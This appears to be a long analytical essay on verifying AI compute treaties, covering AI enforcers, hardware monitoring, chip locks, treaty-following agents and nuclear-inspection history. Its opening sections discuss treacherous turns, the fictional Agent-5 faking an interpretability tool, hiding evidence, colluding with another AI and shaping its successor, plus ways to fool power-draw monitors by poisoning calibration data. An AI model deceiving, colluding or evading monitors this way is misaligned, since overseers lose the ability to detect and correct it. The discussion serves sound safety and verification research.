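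An AI can behave well at first and turn harmful later without having deceived anyone. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, but once it is more capable it finds that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. An enforcer whose goal is to keep detected breaches low might similarly start by deterring cheats and later find it easier to disable the detectors. Its early record would contain nothing suspicious. Bostrom adds that an AI might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers think they have learned something and trust its successor more.

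*AI 2027* describes such a case in its darker ending. Monitors find signs that an AI called Agent-4 is working against its developers, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect its own interests. Agent-5 knows what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading its internal states, which gives correct answers in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 wins more autonomy as it proves its value to the government, and by 2028 it is working inside the military. A much weaker model, Agent-2, does most of the monitoring because the stronger ones cost more to run.

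One true safety argument in Agent-5's favor is that it would refuse malicious requests from bad actors, but this has no bearing on what it would do for its own reasons. Consensus-1, the joint enforcer that eventually replaces it, waits unusually long before betraying anyone because the delay improves its chance of success, and people become more confident with each week that passes without incident.

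Agent-5, an AI in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, lies almost flawlessly. Models that lie clumsily should come first, and developers could catch them. Real models do misbehave at low stakes, as Mythos 5 did in the July test, so a model's record in small roles may be quite informative about current systems. But if developers retrain or discard every model they catch, the models that remain will include any that are good at hiding their misbehavior.

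No amount of good behaviour counts against the idea of a treacherous turn, so the idea alone would be a reason never to trust any AI. A government that wanted to use an enforcer would need conditions that made good behaviour harder to fake.

### Making the record harder to fake

An apparent chance to seize power would tempt even a patient system that believed the chance was real and did not expect a better one. Let r be the probability the system assigns to the chance being real, and q the probability it assigns to reaching full power later by behaving well. If full power is worth the same to the system either way, and a failed attempt ends its prospects, it tries to seize power when r is greater than q.

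Testers can raise r by making the test more convincing, which is difficult when models often recognise tests. Governments can lower q by making promotion uncertain, for example by drawing lots or by keeping a real option to leave the system in a modest role. A system that sees a 20 per cent chance that the opportunity is real would hold back if q were 90 per cent, but if q were 10 per cent it would strike and its supervisors would catch it. But governments that intend to hand over power eventually may struggle to convince a clever system that they might not.

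Separately built systems could also help. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (2000) examines how much more confidence the same amount of testing can give when safety equipment runs two versions of a program side by side. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Testers would need 3 million cases without a failure to show that rate directly. But if one failure in ten comes from a flaw the versions share, both fail together about once in 10,000 cases.

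The same reasoning applies to deception. If three systems from different developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being deceptive, and an enforcement action requires two of them to agree, the probability that at least two are deceptive is 2.8 per cent. Similar training methods would raise that figure, and deceptive systems might make a deal with each other. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, but it bargains with Agent-5 instead of exposing it. *AI 2027 Response* objects that two systems so unequal in power would be unlikely to cooperate. That objection is reasonable for the story, but it is less reassuring for an enforcer made of several equally powerful systems.

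A government could also use a system too simple to scheme. A program that only estimates a data centre's electricity use from heat images has no plans and no concept of promotion, so a clean record is good evidence that it will work on similar cases. Governments could give it more authority without making it cleverer, for instance by letting its readings block a chip shipment. But a state with advanced AI could probably find ways to mislead it, and its record would not be evidence about a general-purpose model that later took over the job.

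### When the model changes

Developers now replace their leading models every few months, so even an informative record may describe a model no longer in use. Behaviour can also change sharply between versions, as the fall in sandbox-breaking from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 suggests, and another update could make it worse by as much. If a treaty produced 50 disputed cases a year and the enforcer's model changed every four months, each model would judge about 17 cases. Even if a model made no errors in those 17 cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 16 per cent.

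Safety engineers have to decide how much of an old record still counts after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated this for a self-driving car with a clean winter record that now faces summer. In their example, an assessor starts out 80 per cent sure that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios in either season, and 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor then asks how confident to be, under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs, that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

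After 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence is 84.4 per cent without a winter record and 89.9 per cent with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The winter record adds about as much confidence as 120 summer scenarios would. A much longer winter record would add little more, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much old evidence can contribute.

The car in this example stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for later work. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues consider new software that people think is better than the old. They note that engineers have long used the records of older mechanical systems to assess their replacements, but that this is harder with software.

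An AI model's good behaviour can't support the belief that a more capable version is no worse, which is the lesson Bostrom warns against. Weather statistics, by contrast, can support the belief that summer is no worse than winter.

Engineers could run the new model on every case that the old one handled. This would quickly build a large record and catch many honest mistakes, but a model that was hiding its intentions until later would behave well on old cases too. Governments could instead keep the same weights for years so that the record grows, but the enforcer would then fall further behind the systems it was supposed to police.

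One advantage of frequent replacement is that it gives a misaligned model less reason to wait. If it expects to be retired in four months, it must act while it is still weak or lose its chance. But Bostrom points out that a model may accept its own end if it expects its successor to pursue the same goals. Agent-4 ensures this by designing Agent-5 itself, although *AI 2027 Response* suggests that a model in its position might be reluctant to build a successor it couldn't be sure of. Replacement therefore works best against patient systems if the outgoing model has no part in training the next one, and a different team trains the new model using a different method. But the more the new model differs from the old one, the less evidence the old record provides about it.

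## Verification jobs AI could be given first

An AI system that helps check compliance can be useful to a treaty even if its record is no evidence of how its successor will behave. Researchers and lawyers have worked on several jobs for such systems, from sorting satellite images to deciding disputes. As the system gains authority, its mistakes do more harm, and the parties have to trust more people and equipment.

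### Sorting satellite and sensor data

Inspectors have to find data centres before they can check what runs in them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists sources that a state can use without its rival's permission, including satellite images, electricity data, customs records and bank transactions. Commercial satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, and infrared sensors can detect the heat from AI chips. A classifier could rank thousands of sites by how much they look like data centres, and analysts would then decide which to examine. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states report and to plan inspections.

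Searching satellite images for hidden data centres requires little trust in the AI, because analysts can look at the same images. It also exposes few secrets, since a foreign satellite could take the pictures anyway. But a state could hide a data centre by building it underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water, or by putting it inside a power plant, where its electricity use would not stand out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), therefore treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory onwards, because few companies make them and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

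A single error in this job does little harm, since it wastes an inspection or leaves a cheating site for other methods to find. False alarms could still outnumber correct ones. Suppose five of 1,000 sites are cheating, and the classifier flags 95 per cent of the cheating sites and 1 per cent of the honest ones. On average it would flag 4.75 cheating sites and about 10 honest ones, so a government that punished every flagged site would punish about two innocent operators for each guilty one.

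A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first and only sites that fail both count as suspects:

| Cheating sites among 1,000 | Share of alarms that are real, one check | Share of alarms that are real, two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 32% | 98% |
| 1 | 9% | 90% |

The better the agreement works, the fewer cheats there are, and the more likely it is that a single alarm is false. Requiring two alarms lowers the share of cheats caught from 95 to about 90 per cent, and the two checks may not be independent. If there are five cheats, and half of the honest sites that set off the first check also set off the second for the same reason, such as an unusual cooling system, then slightly fewer than half of the double alarms come from cheats.

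An alarm is therefore a good reason to send an inspector but a poor one to impose a penalty. An inspector can look at the cooling system, and a visit does far less harm than wrongly accusing a nuclear power of breaking a treaty.

### An inspector that forgets what it read

Inspectors at a suspect site have to check an operator's secrets without taking them away. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this kind of work to an AI model. Both sides would agree in advance on the model, its instructions, the material it may read and the answers it may give. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and can answer only YES or NO.

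Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must keep nothing from one inspection to the next, information must enter and leave only by agreed routes, and the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. They imagine engineers building a published model into a dedicated chip. The parties X-ray the chip to compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut its power to clear its memory.

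Restricting the answer to yes or no limits the damage even if somebody has tampered with the model, because the answer carries at most one bit. A thousand inspections could reveal at most 125 bytes, about one long sentence, while the weights of a leading model take up many billions of bytes. One bit can still give away too much if the parties agree on the wrong question. Washington is entitled to know whether a run exceeded the cap, but learning whether a rival's model can break into the US power grid might help it decide when to attack.

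In an early test, Shumailov and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand small networks of linked points and asked whether a proposed colouring ever gave two linked points the same colour. The model was right only 35 per cent of the time, and it recognised only 14 per cent of the correct colourings. Models have improved greatly since then, but the finding that Gemini did better when it wrote a program to check the colouring is still useful. An AI inspector could similarly write a short program to add up the compute in the logs, and engineers from both countries could read the program before anyone ran it.

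Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype of a system like this. They ran three small open models, with seven to nine billion weights each, in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. The models had to answer questions about private documents without revealing certain details. When questions were designed to extract those details, the unprotected models revealed them in between half and all of their answers, depending on the model and the task. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added another model that checked each answer and had suspicious ones rewritten. After that, at most 5 per cent of answers leaked anything.

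One leak in every 20 answers would be far too many for state secrets, but these models could reply in free text, and an inspector limited to two words could leak much less. The protection added about nine seconds to check an answer and another 29 to rewrite it, which hardly matters in an inspection. Duddu and He also noticed that the time a model takes to reply can reveal the length of its answer, so they made every reply take equally long.

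The method's trust assumptions are more of a problem. Duddu and He have to assume that the chip maker is honest, because its keys certify that the sealed environment is genuine. They also leave aside most attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. Their machine used chips from Intel and Nvidia, both American companies, so Beijing would have reason to object.

A published model is also easier to deceive. Shumailov and colleagues point out that outsiders can fully check the system only if the model and code are open, but anyone with a copy can privately test ways to fool it. A government planning to cheat could try thousands of versions of its false logs until one passed. The parties could keep several models ready and pick one at random on the day, although a trick that fools one model often works on others.

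### Checking what a data centre really runs

Even an honest, leakproof inspector gets the wrong answer from false logs, so somebody has to check the logs against the machines. In the earlier example, a data centre drew far more electricity than its declared work should have needed. Suppose its operator had declared that the chips spent the month running a chatbot for customers. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check four claims: the chips did the declared work, that work was allowed, the chips did nothing else, and the operator has no large stock of chips elsewhere. All four checks need to be strong, because a cheat has to get past only the weakest one.

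Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four claims without the others.

1. **Security features in the chips.** Each chip in the data centre would run only approved system software and sign a record of the model, code and data it used. If the operator had trained two models at 90 per cent of the cap and then merged them, the records should show all three steps. No other layer gives such a clear view, but this one relies on chips that the suspect owns and may have designed. Researchers with small budgets have broken security features made by leading companies. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million insecure chips at about $120 billion.

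2. **Taps on the network.** Devices on the cables between chips would copy a random sample of the traffic. Training a large model requires chips to exchange much more data than answering customers does, so the traffic would not fit the operator's story. But tapping every connection would mean redesigning the hardware around the chips, and the tap is useless if the traffic is encrypted and the inspectors have no key. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method, which is to leave fast connections only within groups of, say, 128 chips. The slow connections between groups would be enough for a chatbot but not for efficient training across groups.

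3. **Sensors outside the chips.** Inspectors would rerun a random sample of the declared chatbot work on their own secure machines and estimate how much power all of it should have used. A power meter at the data centre would then show how much electricity was left unexplained. This is the most direct answer to the suspicious power bill, but a small secret run could disappear into the measurement error.

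4. **Whistleblowers.** Engineers would meet inspectors regularly in person, which makes it harder for a government to stop them from reporting a secret run.

5. **Interviews.** Inspectors would question staff separately about what the data centre did that month and look for contradictions.

6. **Intelligence services.** The rival's spies could look for evidence without anybody's permission, as they do now.

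The verification layers that rely on people need little new technology. Google's paper on its Gemini model listed 1,254 contributors, and it is hard to keep that many people quiet. But a government could give a secret training run to a small, loyal team, and AI that writes code makes smaller teams possible. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse such work and report it.

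Layers can protect each other, because whoever tampers with a chip or falsifies a log might talk. But false alarms accumulate. If each of the six layers independently flags 1 per cent of honest sites by mistake, about 6 per cent of them will get at least one flag, or 58 sites in the example with 1,000. The parties would need to decide in advance how many layers must agree before they do more than ask questions.

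AI would be most useful for designing follow-up tests. Fixed software can run only the tests its developers thought of. Human auditors can design new tests as they learn more, but they remember what they see. Baker and colleagues think AI auditors might combine the strengths of both, though in 2025 they could not say when AI agents would be reliable enough.

### What a power cable reveals

Researchers tested parts of the sensor layer on real hardware in 2026. Chips already report their own power use, but the operator controls the software that reads these figures and could forge them or replay old ones. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded it in five-second stretches as it trained and ran 17 open models and did 25 kinds of work unrelated to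 AI. A classifier distinguished training a model, running one and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable because the chip's power use drops briefly each time it pauses its heavy calculation to update the weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as ordinary use in four ways, testing each disguise against a classifier trained on the others. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth hid small updates to an add-on set of weights among stretches of ordinary use, and the classifier caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A separate rule based on the drop in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheat who escaped detection would still train more slowly.

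A classifier that learns from known disguises may miss new ones. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught a monitor only what permitted work looked like on the chip, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within ordinary use, and typically did so within three seconds.

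The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and the chip was idle for most of that time. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips, because a large training run would use thousands of chips at once. But a compliant data centre might also set off thousands of alarms when it switched thousands of chips to a new job.

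A cheat could tamper with the recording of permitted work that the monitor learns from. In one test, Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. This hid one disguised run completely, and no alarm revealed the problem. Inspectors can test a monitor that raises no alarms by running some training that they know about. But the corrupted monitor still caught almost all undisguised training, so the inspectors' test runs have to be disguised as a cheat would disguise them.

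Both experiments used one chip. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model has, and a real operator would declare many more kinds of work. Kimpson compares the monitor's alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which start an investigation but do not establish guilt.

Inspectors can start work before all this technology is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review published in April 2026, rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The review cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI whose top level includes surprise inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for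 missing technology, so a government that lets more inspectors in could sign an agreement sooner.

### Chips that block forbidden work

In the jobs described so far, a person could review every alarm before anything happened. A device that stops a chip from running forbidden work is the first that lets a machine act without that review.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes such a device, which resembles the sealed box in *AI 2027*. Inside the box, everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through a second, simpler processor. This processor could encrypt data, sign statements about the chip's work, and enforce rules through its software. In a version that Scher and Thiergart describe, the box destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

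To enforce a compute cap, the processor could count the calculations a chip had contributed to a training run and stop the chip when the run reached the cap. A simple counter would miss an operator who trained two models, each at 90 per cent of the cap, and merged them, so the processor would also need to track which earlier runs each set of weights came from. Baker and colleagues discuss a related design in which chips slow down unless they regularly receive a signed confirmation that their owner is complying. Without these signatures, a hidden data centre would soon become useless.

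Errors in this job do more harm. With the error rates from the earlier example, automatic locks would shut down about ten honest sites along with the five cheating ones before anyone had looked at the evidence. A stolen key or a fault common to all the devices could stop most of a country's AI at once, including any that its army and hospitals used.

Baker and colleagues consider two ways to reduce this danger. Enforcement could require approval from several parties, so that no government alone could switch off another's chips. Alternatively, each government could issue the permits for its own chips while the inspectors see every permit. The inspectors would then know about every active data centre but could not shut any down, which a great power would probably find easier to accept.

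It seems better to give the power to act first to a chip lock than to a general-purpose model with a good record. With a chip lock, the parties would have to trust the box, the software and whoever holds the keys, but not the judgement of a large AI model.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider new chip designs, additions to existing chips and changes to software alone as possible starting points for engineers. One option reuses the network hardware that chips already use to communicate. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

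Baker and colleagues count only $4.1 million in grants for these devices in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware in 2025. They conclude that until much more research and testing is done, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers.

### Agents bound by a treaty

A chip lock can enforce only rules that engineers can turn into measurements. *Treaty-Following AI* covers broader promises, such as not using AI agents to attack another country's power grid or support a coup. A state's own agents would refuse to break these promises.

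One reason to build AI agents that refuse forbidden orders is to reduce the need for inspections. A rival that had to monitor everything a government did with its agents would learn many secrets. If it could instead confirm that the agents were built to refuse such orders, it would have less need to watch what they did. Agents without these limits might also look for loopholes in the treaty, whether or not their government told them to.

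One legal question the design raises is who is responsible for an agent's actions. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends treating them as actions of the state that deployed the agent, under an updated reading of the UN International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility. It rejects legal personhood for AI agents as unnecessary and possibly harmful. Under this approach, if an American agent broke the treaty, China would have a claim against the United States, which could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

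The parties would also need to settle how the agent should read the treaty. It could apply the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning in light of its purpose. An agent ordered to merge two models, each trained at 90 per cent of the cap, might find that the wording alone allows both training runs. It would probably refuse if it also considered the cap's purpose, which is to limit how powerful a model can become. The parties could instead write their own rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal for hard cases, which would be safer because two agents might otherwise read the same clause differently.

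*Treaty-Following AI* answers the objection that the idea is too radical by noting that developers already train models to follow written principles, and that Scale AI marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained partly on the laws of war. The paper acknowledges that current agents have weaknesses, but predicts that they will become much more capable. It also argues that states could begin before lawyers had settled the question of responsibility, although settling it would make the arrangement stronger.

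These replies leave open how Washington would know that Beijing's agents follow the treaty. Chips that sign records of the models they run could show that a government was using the agreed agent, but not that the agent would refuse in a crisis. A government could also keep a second, unrestricted agent, or leave the forbidden work to a private company, since the proposal covers only agents that states deploy.

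Scher and Thiergart think that, with a few years of serious work, developers could probably design AI systems at the 2024 level of capability to refuse orders that violate agreements. They think this might be as difficult as alignment in general for much more capable systems. Treaty-following agents would therefore be most dependable while they are fairly weak. An agent could make a serious mistake by refusing a lawful order in an emergency, or by carrying out an attack because it had misread a clause.

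### AI arbitrators

A treaty-following agent interprets the treaty only for its own government, whereas an arbitrator decides for both sides. Businesses have begun to use AI as an arbitrator. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which runs private proceedings to settle business disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system reads the submissions and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it. Both sides have to agree to use the system.

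The stakes are modest because a wrong decision usually costs one company some money, and a court can set an award aside on narrow grounds such as fraud. The human arbitrator can also catch errors before they take effect, though a reviewer who sees mostly good drafts may start to approve them without much thought.

Construction disputes are a sensible place to start because arbitrators have already decided a great many of them, and the drafts can be compared with those decisions. A new compute treaty would have no past cases, but the parties could create some by asking American and Chinese lawyers and engineers to settle a few hundred invented disputes, such as the one about the two merged runs. They could then check how often an AI arbitrator reached the same decisions on cases it had not seen and, where it differed, whether the humans had agreed among themselves.

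Even if the AI's decisions matched the panel's, a government that lost could refuse to comply, because no court can seize a government's property the way it can seize a company's.

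## How inspection powers grew from Open Skies to nuclear safeguards

Between the 1950s and 2015, states let foreign inspectors see more and more of what they had once kept secret. They usually agreed to a further step only after something had gone wrong, and they kept the power to punish violations for themselves. Governments can also turn inspectors away, just as they can ignore arbitrators, and several have done so.

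### Looking from above

In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower offered to exchange complete plans of American and Soviet military bases and to let each country photograph the other from the air. Both sides feared a surprise attack, which would be harder to prepare under aerial surveillance. Khrushchev rejected the offer, which became known as Open Skies, as spying. The Soviet Union would have revealed more than the United States, because Soviet diplomats could already learn a lot about American forces from newspapers and road maps, while Soviet secrecy hid how few long-range bombers the country had.

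The United States then looked without permission, flying U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory from 1956 until the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August, an American satellite returned its first photographs. The superpowers first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), they relied on satellites and other remote sensors to verify that agreement because the Soviets still saw inspections as a cover for espionage. So the first form of inspection both governments accepted was one they could hardly have prevented. Later treaties forbade jamming the satellites or hiding mobile missiles under nets.

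### From single reactors to whole countries

Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can be rearranged to enrich it for bombs. Eisenhower proposed an international agency in 1953 to spread nuclear power without spreading weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Many states resisted inspection, so the agency's first rules, in 1961, covered only small research and experimental reactors. The agency negotiated inspections facility by facility, often when one country sold another a reactor or fuel, so a government could run an inspected reactor next to an uninspected one. During the 1960s the rules grew to cover power reactors and fuel plants. Governments at the time would have seen unannounced visits, now routine at some plants, as an intolerable breach of sovereignty.

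The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 persuaded many leaders that this was not enough. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and agreed to let inspectors check all their nuclear material. Some feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear powers eased that fear by opening some of their own commercial plants to inspectors.

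The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s. It works much like a financial audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples, compare buildings with their floor plans, and leave seals and cameras so they don't have to measure everything again next time. They return every month, three months or year, depending on roughly how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

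Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they choose containers at random. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers and the government has taken a little plutonium from 50 of them. If inspectors measure 44 containers precisely, they have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50. If the government has emptied just five, they need to check about 370 for the same chance, but an empty container is so light that a quick test is enough. The agency aims for a 90 per cent chance of noticing the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics say a weapon might need only half that much, or even an eighth.

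The agreement gave inspectors very little power to look for material that a government had not declared. Its negotiators thought that intelligence agencies would find secret plants, that most countries couldn't carry out every step from ore to bomb on their own, and that no government would accept searches of its territory.

### Soldiers inspecting soldiers

Meanwhile, armies in Europe worried that a military exercise might be the start of an invasion. In Stockholm in 1986, 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe, agreed to announce large exercises in advance. A state that suspected an unannounced one could send up to four inspectors for 48 hours to check from the ground or the air. The host couldn't refuse, but it had to accept no more than three inspections a year. Mikhail Gorbachev had dropped the old Soviet objection to inspectors, and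 in August 1987 American officers watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles followed in December 1987. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors counted and measured them. Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits to the other's declared bases over 13 years, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Teams of 30 monitors lived beside a missile plant in each country and checked what left through the gates. At the Soviet plant, they used an X-ray machine called CargoScan.

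Building on that experience, the superpowers extended inspections to long-range missiles in the 1991 START treaty, with up to 28 a year. Inspectors still went only to sites the host had declared, so each side continued to rely on satellites and spies to find secret bases.

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's offer in 1989 as a test of Soviet openness. The resulting Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let members fly unarmed planes over each other's entire territory, with the host's officers on board. The cameras could show details no smaller than about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Any member could buy copies of the pictures, which helped countries without satellites. The United States agreed to accept up to 42 flights a year, and so did Russia and Belarus together.

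Russia and Belarus did not ratify the Open Skies Treaty until 2001, and it came into force in 2002, 47 years after the Geneva summit. It grew to 34 member states, which had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020.

### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared uranium and found none missing. At the same time, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited.

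The world learned this only because an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 and the UN Security Council's ceasefire terms then let inspectors go almost anywhere. In June Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away. In September Iraq held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not give up documents they had found. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, later compared Iraq's effect on nuclear inspection with Chernobyl's effect on nuclear safety.

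The IAEA first made better use of powers it already had, such as testing for traces of nuclear material and asking for the designs of new plants earlier. To go beyond declared sites, it needed a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also report its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories and its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places with a day's notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, for instance by wiping surfaces for uranium particles. If the state says it can't let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a nearby place or in some other way.

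Each state has to accept the protocol separately, usually through its parliament. At the end of 2024, 27 years after the protocol's approval, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both the basic agreement and the protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the basic agreement, and four had neither. Inspections have become a large routine operation. The IAEA counted over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 locations in 2024.

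Seven states have tried to get nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and according to Baker the basic agreement failed to alert inspectors to six of the programmes, all but North Korea's. The protocol has no known failure, but its record is thin because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while applying it. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites there, partly by following tips from governments. Such tips seem to be essential everywhere, because the agency has no satellites or spies of its own to find a secret plant. The agency adds credibility, because other governments may doubt an accusation that rests on American intelligence, but inspectors from a neutral body can go and look.

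### The Iran deal

Iran hid two enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, until others exposed them in 2002 and 2009. Its 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China went further than the protocol. Iran agreed to apply the protocol again, to let the IAEA monitor its uranium mills for 25 years and its production of centrifuge parts for 20, and to buy nuclear equipment only through a channel that the other parties could watch. Any dispute between Iran and the agency over access to a suspicious site could last no longer than 24 days.

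According to IAEA reports, Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits when the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

### Powers that states took back

North Korea had shown much earlier how little inspectors could do about a government that wanted them gone. It first admitted inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Their samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its exit, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production. The deal collapsed in 2002, and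 North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it declared that it had left the treaty, and in October 2006, about 14 years after the inspectors detected the false declaration, it tested a bomb.

The United States and Russia also took back powers they had granted each other. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned intermediate-range missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty that banned such missiles. It withdrew from Open Skies in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and Russia followed in December 2021. The remaining 32 members still conduct flights, but not over the United States or Russia, the countries Eisenhower had wanted to open to inspection.

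New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year. They had carried out 328 in total when the pandemic interrupted inspections in March 2020. Russia declined to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty, the last one limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

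In Iran, inspectors' access collapsed within days. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

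An Iranian law suspending inspectors' access came into force on 2 July 2025. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on practical steps to resume inspections, and in November the IAEA reported that its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. All inspections stopped again in February 2026, the month the United States and Israel attacked Iran a second time. In June, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the two sides had signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war and that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, but inspections at the bombed sites did not take place.

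On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and because both can veto Council action, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers such action unlikely. In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume inspections when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

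The United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to let inspections resume at the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Nobody outside Iran has verified what happened to its 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade and would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors would normally check such material every month, so they have missed about 17 checks. Letting them back in would not fully repair the gap, because an audit depends on an unbroken record from seals, cameras and measurements. Once that record is broken, inspectors have to reconstruct where the material has been.

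### How far the comparison holds for AI

Baker studied nuclear inspection to see whether states could verify an agreement on AI, and is cautiously hopeful that they could. This conclusion covers only AI training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. The chips would record their own work, and inspectors would track them much as the IAEA tracks fuel rods. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main objections governments raised to nuclear inspection would be no harder to address for AI.

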